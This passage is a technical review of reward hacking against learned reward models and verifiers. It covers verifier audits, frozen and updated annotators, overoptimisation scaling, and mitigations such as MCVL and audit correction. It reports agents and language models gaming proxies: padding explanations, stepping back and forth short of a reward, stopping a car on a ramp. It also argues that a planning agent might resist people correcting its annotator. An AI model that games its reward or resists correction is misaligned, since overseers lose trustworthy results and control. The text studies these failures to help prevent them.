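Agents trained on the true reward scored 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher. EPIC put both Bouncing Balls annotators far from the true reward, although agents trained with them performed well. In Reacher, it ranked the two annotators in the wrong order. DARD ranked the annotators correctly in both environments, but the size of its distances is hard to interpret. In Reacher, return was lower by more than half when the distance was 0.064 instead of 0.050, while a much larger increase in distance in Bouncing Balls came with a drop in return of about a tenth.

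DARD also needs an accurate model of the environment. Wulfe and colleagues found the method poorly suited to tasks where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward. In those tasks, small errors in the annotator outweigh the differences in reward between transitions.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that EPIC can give a positive distance between two rewards that rank every policy identically, and that DARD has no proven bound on how much true reward an agent could lose. They define a family of distances, also called STARC, that in finite environments are small if and only if the worst-case loss is low. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance of the same form.

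Estimating a STARC distance is harder outside such small environments. In Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward, so they ranked the three rewards correctly, but nobody could tell from 0.90 alone that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward.

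### Why a small error guarantees so little

An experimenter might hope that a sufficiently accurate annotator is safe to train against. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when this is true. They measure the annotator's error as its average distance from the true reward on the data distribution $D$, as a fraction of the true reward's range:

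$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat r(s,a)-r^*(s,a)|}{\max r^*-\min r^*}\right]\le\varepsilon$$

*Regret* is the true return lost by following the proxy's best policy, scaled so that 0 is the best possible policy and 1 the worst. If the data distribution $D$ gives some probability to every state and action, then for any level of regret, a small enough error guarantees staying below it. But for any fixed error $\varepsilon$, however small, there are data distributions on which an annotator can meet that error and its best policy can still have high regret.

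The proof constructs such an annotator from a bad policy whose state-action pairs make up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. The annotator gives those pairs the highest possible reward and copies the true reward everywhere else. It is wrong on less than $\varepsilon$ of the data, and by at most the full range of the reward, so its average error as a fraction of that range is below $\varepsilon$. The bad policy collects the maximum reward at every step, which makes it optimal under the proxy.

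Collecting better data may not help if there are many ways to behave badly. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the environment allows 100 bad policies that share no state-action pairs. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one has a share of 1% or less, whatever the data distribution. The same construction works for that policy. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training also penalises the agent for moving away from a starting policy.

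This worst-case result proves that a dangerous annotator can pass the test, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training produces one, and the agent might never find the bad policy. However, in Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm example, a network trained in the usual way had high test accuracy and still made a severe error on behaviour missing from its data.

### Seven verifiers and an exact reference

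*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports an audit that did predict what training would do. The task uses access-control policies, the rules that determine whether a software agent may take an action. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role, the tool and the destination of the data. A program can list all 124,416 possible combinations of feature values and the decision for each.

A language model receives a case, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. Because the program has the decision for every combination of features, it can compute which features mattered. Suppose a rule blocks interns from sending passwords to public websites. Role, content and destination then determine the decision whatever the other seven features are, and no smaller subset of the three is enough. These three features are called a minimal sufficient reason.

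Another program extracts the features that the explanation cites. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall $R$ is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The true reward is

$$r^*=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. The researchers then built seven kinds of imperfect verifier, each spoiling one part of this calculation:

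- The outcome-only verifier checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency verifier checks how far the cited features settle the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones.
- The recall-only verifier leaves out precision.
- The noisy verifier randomly adds or removes cited features.
- The coarse verifier can't tell related features apart.
- The stale verifier lacks one of the rules.
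- The last verifier uses a language model to extract the cited features.

Only the last of these contains a learned model. The others imitate common shortcuts in verifier design.

For the audit, the researchers wrote test explanations for 60 cases. Some were faithful, some were partial, and others cited every feature, gave no reasons, stated the wrong decision or cited only irrelevant features. The researchers computed selection error and the *signed gap*, which is the average proxy reward minus the average true reward. They call a verifier optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

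The first audit covered a single set of rules and took place before training. A second audit, on the varied sets of rules used in training, came after the first training runs. The last column of the table gives the true reward on 96 unseen cases after 150 training steps, with two figures for settings run with two seeds (random starting conditions). The model was Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.731 at the start.

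| Verifier | Selection error, first audit | Selection error, second audit | Signed gap, second audit | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (control) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.838 / 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667 / 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.043 | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
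| Noise, 15% | 0.143 | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678 / 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.308 | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.030 | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844 / 0.806 |
| Stale | 0.023–0.042 | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875 / 0.840 |
| Language model | not run | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

### Padding, saturation, dilution and harmless gaps

With the sufficiency verifier, the model learned *padding*, which means citing extra features that did not matter. In the first run, the proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One late explanation cited eight features, but only three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision 3/8, so its true reward was $2\times0.375/1.375=0.55$, but the verifier gave it 1. The recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour. The explanations did not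 become longer, so monitoring length alone would not have detected the padding.

With the outcome-only verifier, nearly every explanation stated the right decision and earned the full reward (*saturation*). As a result, the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps, and its true reward drifted slightly downwards.

Random noise caused *dilution*, in which training continues but much of the signal is wasted. At 15% noise per feature, about 80% of explanations have at least one of their ten features misread ($1-0.85^{10}$), so this noise is much harsher than the same percentage in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. The result also depended on the training algorithm. With an earlier version that did not limit the size of each update, the model's true reward collapsed to 0.083 at 15% noise.

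The stale and coarse verifiers had mostly *harmless gaps*. The stale verifier's scores ended at 0.619 and 0.458, far below the true rewards of 0.875 and 0.840, but it still ranked most explanations correctly, and the training method uses only score differences within a group. One of the two coarse runs lost slightly more than the researchers had allowed for a harmless gap.

The language-model verifier is the best example of why to measure rankings. At the start of training, it gave explanations an average score of 0.884, compared with a true reward of 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the model to exploit the verifier. The second audit found few ranking errors, and the trained model did as well as the controls. This evidence comes from one run with one verifier, and the audit took place after the run.

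Selection error and the signed gap together distinguish most of these outcomes. When ranking errors were common, a positive gap was associated with padding and a negative gap with dilution. When ranking errors were rare, there was little or no harm. Identifying saturation also requires a short trial run to measure how often all the explanations in a group earn the same reward. The researchers wrote down the padding prediction before the sufficiency run, though without a timestamp, and formally registered the prediction for the recall-only verifier.

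The audit could detect padding because some of its test explanations cited every feature. The researchers knew their verifiers' formulas, so they could work out which explanations to include. With an ordinary learned annotator, nobody knows in advance which behaviour it will overrate. An experimenter can add random, failed and deliberately strange trajectories, as well as exploits from earlier runs, but the agent may still find an exploit unlike any of them.

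### The size of the damage

The researchers also tried to predict how much true reward each verifier would cost. They defined damage as the control's final true reward minus that of the model trained on the imperfect verifier, and fitted

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

where $s$ is the selection error in the second audit and $u$ is the share of steps in which the model learned anything. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, this gives $1.81\times0.209\times0.547=0.207$, and the measured damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only run it gives 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158.

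The sufficiency verifier and the 15% noise verifier had similar selection errors and did similar total damage (0.204 and 0.232 for sufficiency, 0.193 and 0.223 for noise). But the sufficiency runs did this damage in only 55 to 66% of the steps, while the noisy runs updated the model at every step. The difference between the slopes therefore doesn't simply mean that optimistic verifiers do more harm.

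The formula failed when the researchers rebuilt the experiment in different software. Using the original slope, it predicted damage of 0.311 for the first new sufficiency run, but the measured damage was 0.084. In ten such runs, with two language models and various settings, the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, while the original average was 0.218. The damage was positive and the cited features increased in every run, so the padding did replicate. Optimistic verifiers again had the steeper slope, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

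Nobody knows why the original damage was so much larger. The researchers tested three technical explanations and ruled out each one. Matching the number of trainable parameters changed the damage only from 0.084 to 0.083. Storing those parameters at higher precision gave 0.076. Compressing the rest of the model to 4 bits, as in the original, gave 0.034, even further from the original result. Weaker controls are not the main reason either. In the higher-precision run, the control scored 0.826, only 0.045 below the original average, while the padding model scored 0.750, almost 0.1 above its original counterparts.

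The starting model's ability affected the damage in one case. With Phi-3.5-mini, the damage was 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero, but it rose to 0.087 after longer preparatory training on example explanations. A stronger start did not clearly increase the damage for Qwen3-4B, so the researchers describe ability as a threshold for the exploit.

The audit gave similar results on 14 policies adapted from real, publicly available access policies, with selection errors of 0.488 for the outcome-only verifier and 0.165 for the sufficiency verifier. Training showed no measurable damage from any verifier, because the task was too easy. Real decisions usually depended on one or two features, the untrained model already scored 0.759, and even the control learned nothing in 85 of 150 steps.

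When the researchers tested the original padding model on five of these real policies without further training, it still cited almost everything. Its precision was among the lowest of the six models compared, but its combined score of 0.779 was the highest, because the formula for combining precision and recall favours citing too much on these policies. Although the differences in combined score were within the margin of error, no one looking only at that score would have had reason to suspect the model.

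## Running the agent against a frozen or an updated annotator

An audit covers only the trajectories that someone thought to include, while training lets the agent search for others. The trajectories it finds depend on whether the annotator keeps learning during the run and whether the agent starts from scratch. Researchers have used three protocols.

| Protocol | Annotator | Agent | Question it answers |
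|---|---|---|---|
| Updated run | Keeps learning from new labels | Trains alongside the annotator | Does the whole procedure, including the labeller, produce a good agent? |
| Fresh-agent run | Frozen | New, trains from scratch | Can the annotator teach the task by itself? |
| Continued run | Frozen | Already trained, keeps training | Does the annotator still work when an existing agent optimises it further? |

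An updated run can give a good result even if the final annotator still has errors. The labeller may have corrected each error as the agent found it, and this agent may never have reached the others.

The proxy return is also harder to interpret in an updated run, because the annotator that computes it keeps changing. In their work on Atari, Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the annotator's output every 100,000 steps so that its rewards averaged zero over the labelled clips. As the agent improves, better clips join the labelled set, so the same play can earn less than it did before. To compare returns across the run, an experimenter should save copies of the annotator and score all the trajectories with the same copy.

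### Pong and nine Atari games

The earliest case comes from Christiano and colleagues, whose method runs the agent against an updated annotator. They removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. In one variant, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training.

In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so the volleys became extremely long. Christiano and colleagues do not explain why. A plausible reason is that early play contains many lost points and few won ones, so the annotator learned mostly that missing the ball is bad. An endless volley scores zero, which is better than losing but much worse than winning. The true score in such a run could therefore improve and then stall, without the collapse that usually signals exploitation.

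That annotator was trained only on early play. Ibarz and colleagues tested the frozen annotator under much more favorable conditions. They first completed runs with an updated annotator in nine games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Seaquest. For each game, they took the annotator from the most successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

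The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents in the updated runs, even though its rewards came from a fully trained annotator from the first step, which should have made its task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the proxy return rose sharply.

The same annotators had not ruined the scores of agents that trained alongside them. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, agents in updated runs averaged about 3,000 points, compared with 4,640 for agents trained on the game score. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to badly timed rewards. Suppose an annotator gives a reward just before the character picks up a treasure. It will rank most clips correctly, because in normal play the character goes on to pick up the treasure. But an agent that stops just short of the treasure and steps back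 and forth could collect the reward repeatedly.

The published curves of the collapse show only one run per game, and all the runs in a game used the same annotator, so we can't estimate from them how often a successful annotator has such a loophole. The comparison also freezes the annotator and starts a new agent, which takes its own route through the game. Either change could explain the collapse. A continued run would help to separate them, but Ibarz and colleagues do not report one.

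They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen annotators. In some runs with updated annotators, the game score temporarily dropped as the annotator's rewards rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

### Why a new agent may fail where the old one succeeded

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted a whole study, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, to the Atari test, which had taken up half a page of a longer paper. They call the agent that trains alongside the annotator the *sampler* and the new agent the *relearner*. In their view, a method whose reward works only for the sampler has learned a policy, not really a reward function. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different kind of agent.

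Their main experiment used Half Cheetah, the simulated running robot, whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A program made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, in 50 rounds of 40. The experimenters varied only how long the sampler trained in total, from 1 million to 8 million steps, which meant 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds. For each training length, they trained ten annotators and then five relearners on each, for a total of 50 relearners.

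Longer training made the samplers better and the relearners worse, even though the number of comparisons was the same. With 8 million steps, the sampler was already running well when most of the clips were recorded, so nearly all of them had a high true reward. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from poor to good running.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the annotator overfits to good running and gives poor guidance to a beginner. As a simplified example, suppose every clip shows the robot running at between 8 and 10 metres per second. The labels train the annotator to score 10 above 8, but they are consistent with any reward for standing still. The sampler no longer stands still, so it never encounters this part of the reward function, but a relearner starts there. If the annotator gives standing still and slow walking about the same reward, the relearner gains nothing by speeding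 up. It would even lose reward by running if the annotator happened to score standing still higher.

Only the second of these is exploitation. McKinney and colleagues define a relearning failure by its low true return, which does not distinguish the two, so anyone repeating the study should also compare the relearner's proxy return with the sampler's.

Another of their experiments shows the second case more clearly. A 20-by-20 grid has a wall across the middle with a gap two cells wide, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. Samplers mostly stayed inside, so the annotator had few examples from the outer half and sometimes gave cells there a higher reward than any inside. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging the rewards of five networks removed these failures in this grid.

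Longer sampler training does not always have this effect. In a 10-by-10 grid with a single rewarding corner, it moved the annotator further from the true reward, as measured by EPIC distance, but the relearners did no worse. McKinney and colleagues computed the relearner's policy in the grids directly from the learned reward, so it couldn't get stuck early in training. The grid result therefore doesn't really contradict their explanation for Half Cheetah.

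A later study had more success with new agents. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started with flawed hand-written rewards and learned a correction from comparisons between the current agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy. New agents trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control. The hand-written part may have helped by giving a new agent some guidance even where there are no comparisons.

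These agents also trained for longer than the agents used during the repair. Longer training improved the result in the pandemic task, but in glucose control, performance got worse when training went on much longer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. Stopping at that point can leave later errors undetected.

### When the existing agent continues

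Continued runs are rarer. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) include one as a baseline in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. They built a loophole into each environment's observed reward. Before the agent could reach it, they trained a network to predict the observed rewards. They then froze the network and let the agent continue in the full environment, with the network's predictions as its only reward.

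In five of the seven tasks, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward, so a frozen annotator can be good enough even when it has learned from limited data. In the three robot tasks, that data came from random movements. This is a milder test than continuing with an expert, because the agent had also learned only from random movements when the annotator was frozen.

In the absent-supervisor grid, the true score fell sharply. The shortest path to the goal crosses a punishment cell, which reduces the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The network had learned to predict rewards in a version where the supervisor was always present, and its predictions were no longer accurate in the full version, where the supervisor was absent half the time. Nine of the ten runs scored below the worst run trained on the true reward.

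In another grid, where the agent waters tomatoes, the observed return rose well above what real watering could earn while the true score dropped. In one of the ten runs with Ant, a four-legged robot, the agent found an error in the network itself. The predicted return rose far beyond what the robot could achieve, and the robot's true performance collapsed. The average over ten runs hardly showed this, so the experimenter should plot each run separately.

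### How updating closes a loophole

Updating the annotator turns the agent's exploits into training data. When the agent finds a behaviour that the annotator overrates, the labeller sees clips of it, and the annotator learns to give it less reward. In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues also used the current annotator to recompute the rewards of stored experience each time the agent learned from that experience. Otherwise the agent would have kept learning from the old, inflated rewards after the annotator had improved.

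Updating the annotator can correct an exploit only after the labeller has seen it. The labelling schedule in the Atari runs gave roughly 50 new comparisons per 100,000 steps at the start and about 5 at the end. Five comparisons contain ten randomly chosen clips. If an exploit fills 5% of the agent's play, the chance that at least one of ten clips shows it is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. If it fills half of the play, the chance is over 99%. This may be why some updated runs got worse before they recovered. The annotator also received new human labels only about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps.

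*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a better way to choose the examples. The annotator is a classifier that estimates from a camera image the probability that the task is complete, and the reward is the logarithm of this probability. If the classifier is frozen, a robot can learn to reach situations that are unlike any in the training images and that the classifier mistakes for success.

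One remedy, called VICE, treats every situation that the robot reaches as a failure and the user's example images as successes. False successes appear only among the failures, so the classifier learns to reject them. VICE also counts the robot's real successes as failures, but the user's examples look the same and offset them. The other remedy, called RAQ, regularly shows the user the image that the classifier has rated most likely to show success since the last question, and asks whether it does. Singh and colleagues found this better than asking about the images the classifier was least sure of. The images that the classifier rates highly include the false successes that a robot exploits.

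They tested both remedies on a real robot arm. Each task had 80 example images, and the runs with questions used 25 to 75. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | RAQ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

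Some of this improvement may not come from closing loopholes. In two of the three simulated tasks, most runs with the frozen classifier failed, but so did most runs of a control trained on the true reward, which it received only on success. The updated classifiers probably also helped by giving higher rewards as the robot got closer to the goal. The success rates alone can't separate the two effects.

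### What updating may not fix

One shortcut is to collect the exploits from one run, teach them to the annotator, and start again. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a language model trained to reply to patients as a counsellor. Their annotator had learned from psychologists' preferences. The annotator's scores kept rising during training, but the model's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

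They then added about 15,000 pairs to the annotator's original 30,000 or so, each contrasting a good reply with one that showed a known exploit. They retrained the annotator and restarted the language model's training. The benchmark score rose and then fell as before, and most of the exploits were new. The audit would have given little warning, because retraining only changed the annotator's accuracy on test pairs from 78.48% to 78.61%.

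The new annotator stayed frozen, so this result is evidence against a single round of repairs but leaves open whether continual updating would have worked. Baldo and colleagues found that continual correction helps. Every five training steps, another language model read recent replies, looked for undesirable habits that the annotator seemed to reward, and wrote penalties for them. With these penalties the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. A language model grades this benchmark, so the score is only a stand-in for a true score. The model that wrote the penalties was also the main grader, which could favour the penalised runs. Without penalties, scores from a different grader also fell, from 3.85 to 3.54, so that decline does not depend on the main grader.

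Updating an annotator can even make it worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the agent influences what the next annotator learns, because it produces the data for it. They show that when training ignores this influence, as standard training does, the agent can exploit the annotator's blind spots by producing poor outputs that earn high rewards, and feedback on these outputs can reinforce the same errors. Their remedy adds a term to the agent's training that accounts for its effect on the next annotator. This prevented alignment collapse in controlled environments and with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B.

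Updating the annotator may work less well against agents that plan. The Atari agents learned by trial and error, so an exploit had to happen many times before it dominated their play, and the labeller had many chances to see it. A planning agent can use a model of the world to predict that a course of action would earn a high reward without ever having tried it, so there would be no clip to label until the agent carried out the plan. If the agent searches widely enough, it may keep finding situations unlike any in the annotator's training data, and correcting one error would only lead it to exploit another.

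In a game this is only a nuisance, because the experimenter can label the bad episode and start another, but elsewhere the first attempt could do irreversible harm. An agent that understood its own training might also foresee that people would correct the annotator and, if its plan scores well under the current rewards, try to stop them. This argument applies even if every label is correct. It would be much weaker if reward models became accurate in very unfamiliar situations, or if the agent could reliably recognise and avoid such situations. But avoiding everything unfamiliar would also rule out some good plans.

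The Atari results don't settle this, since none of those agents planned. Researchers could test it directly in a proxy-labelled environment by giving a planning agent and a trial-and-error agent the same updated annotator and the same number of labels. If the argument is right, the planner should keep finding new exploits after the other agent has stopped.

### Filtering experience and auditing answers

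Two methods from 2026 leave the source of the reward alone and change which feedback the agent learns from. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), the method that Opryshko and colleagues were testing, filters the agent's experience. In one of their grids, the agent should move a box upwards, but a faulty cell pays +5 whenever the agent steps on it, and an agent that keeps returning to this cell moves the box down. When a reward differs noticeably from what a learned reward model predicts, MCVL takes these steps:

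1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs both copies and scores them with the current reward model and the agent's own estimates of future reward.
3. It keeps the new experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and resets the environment.

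The copy that learns from the +5 starts moving the box down. The reward model has not yet learned to reward this, so that copy gets a lower score, and the agent never trains on the faulty reward. The copies need to train for long enough. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single update, the check was unreliable, because one update hardly changes the agent's behavior.

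MCVL performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks, including the absent-supervisor grid, where the frozen reward model had failed. It made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. It also needs some initial experience free of hacking. Without that experience, it did no better than ordinary training in the box grid, the only task where this was tested.

To protect an agent from a flawed annotator in a proxy-labelled environment, the method's filter would need a second evaluator that does not share the annotator's errors. In these experiments, the environment's observed reward was faulty and the learned reward model was the safeguard. If the reward model already gives the bad behaviour a high score, the filter lets that behaviour through.

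Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* why this extra information is necessary. They study a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. They compare two worlds with the same verifier, one where all the accepted answers are correct and one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same records, and no monitor that reads only those records can tell the two worlds apart. By the same reasoning, retraining an annotator can fix its errors only if the labeller adds information about what is correct.

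Their method, projected audit correction, gets this information by checking some of the accepted answers. Let $p_C$ be the probability that the model gives a correct answer and $p_E$ the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts an answer with probability $p=p_C+p_E$, and ordinary training changes the model's parameters in the direction $g=\nabla p$, which increases acceptance fastest. The correction adds

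$$u=-\lambda\left(\nabla p_A-\frac{g\cdot\nabla p_A}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

where $p_A$ is the probability of the wrong answers that the audits have found, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The first term makes those answers less likely. On its own, it could also make similar correct answers less likely. The second term removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate, so that $g\cdot u=0$. Then, because $p$ is the sum of $p_C$ and $p_E$, whatever the correction takes from accepted errors it adds to correct answers. If it lowers $p_E$ by one percentage point, it raises $p_C$ by one point.

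They tested this with Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a task that requires replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the rest was wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the method audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them.

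The exploit was easy to find and audit. Before reinforcement learning, 30% of the model's training examples were already accepted errors, all of a similar kind, so auditing a quarter of the accepted answers gave plenty of examples. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces and that the correction outweighs the verifier's push towards errors. A rare exploit that no audit caught would not be corrected.

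## Setting how hard the agent optimises

A frozen annotator can work well with one agent and fail with a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to merge a car onto a highway in a traffic simulator. The proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the true reward favoured short journeys. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose while the people in the stopped car waited indefinitely.

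An experimenter who tried only a small network would have concluded that this proxy was safe. It is better to repeat the test at several levels of optimisation pressure while keeping the annotator fixed.

| What to vary | How to raise the pressure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Use a wider or deeper network | Larger networks sometimes learn worse |
| Training time | Train for longer and save copies along the way | Runs with different seeds can diverge late |
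| Action resolution | Let the agent choose finer movements | Finer control may also help with the real task |
| Number of samples | Pick the best of more answers | The model must already be able to give the answer |
| Distance from the starting policy | Weaken the penalty for moving away | Distances from different methods are not comparable |

Each level needs its own control run on the true reward.

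### Sudden drops in true reward

Pan and colleagues used four environments: traffic, a simulated epidemic, a simulated diabetes patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards by hand, each with a known mistake. Some gave a term too little weight, some replaced one measure with another, and one measured traffic speed only near the merge. Their main experiments varied the number of parameters in the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

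The true reward fell as the network grew for five of the nine proxies, and for four of these it fell suddenly at a certain size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the epidemic, for example, the proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. But people had to accept strict rules when few could see any sign of illness, which lowered the true reward.

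Other kinds of optimisation pressure had similar effects. In the traffic simulator, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. When they made the step smaller, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In the epidemic simulator, more testing gave the agent better information and slightly lowered the true reward.

Experimenters can miss a problem if they vary only one factor that affects how hard the agent optimises. Pan and colleagues list four proxy rewards that caused no misalignment, including one for Riverraid that gave too little weight to smooth movement. But when they trained an agent on that proxy for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

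Correlation between the proxy and true rewards did little to prevent the true reward from falling. In most cases the two were still positively correlated across the trained agent's own trajectories, including cases where the true reward had fallen.

Pan and colleagues chose the mistakes themselves, so their numbers should not carry over to learned annotators, though the sudden drops probably do. A car either merges or doesn't, so behaviour can change abruptly once an agent can learn the alternative, whatever assigns the reward. Learned annotators can also fail in situations missing from their labelled data, as with Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm, and a stronger agent can reach more of those situations.

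### Distance from the starting policy

Researchers who train language models usually measure pressure by how far the policy has moved from where it started. The standard measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the new policy, and $y$ is an answer drawn from $\pi$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the starting policy gives each of four answers with a probability of 25%. If training makes it always give the first, the divergence is $\log(1/0.25)=1.39$ nats. If the first answer's probability only rises to 70% and the others fall to 10% each, the divergence is $0.7\log 2.8+0.3\log 0.4=0.45$ nats. The divergence is infinite if the new policy does something the starting policy never does.

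Best-of-n sampling has a divergence that depends only on the number of answers, $n$, as long as no answers tie. Rank all possible answers by proxy reward and let $u$ be an answer's position between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The starting policy spreads its answers evenly over $u$, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

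Best-of-$n$ is an easy first test because it needs no training. The experimenter samples one large pool of answers and scores each with both the proxy and the true reward. They then take the true score of the answer with the highest proxy score in each subset, and average it over all subsets of size $n$. Repeating this for each $n$ gives the curve of true score against $n$, from $n=1$ up to the size of the pool.

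### The gold model and its two curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to find out how the true score changes as optimisation increases. Human judgements would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they took the true score from a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences collected for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

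The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold model's score. They set the starting policy's average score to zero.

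With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gold scores followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it later bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

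The peak of each curve is where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n,

$$\alpha-2\beta d=0,\quad\text{so}\quad d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{bon}}=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0,\quad\text{so}\quad d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}\quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{RL}}=\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

Take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ as an illustration. Best-of-n then peaks at $d=2$, a divergence of 4, which takes about 148 samples:

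| Samples $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A best-of-n test that stopped at 16 samples would show only improvement. At 60,000 samples, the answers would still be better than the starting policy's. The gain would fall back to zero only at a divergence of 16 from the starting policy, or about 24 million samples, so best-of-n applies mild optimisation pressure.

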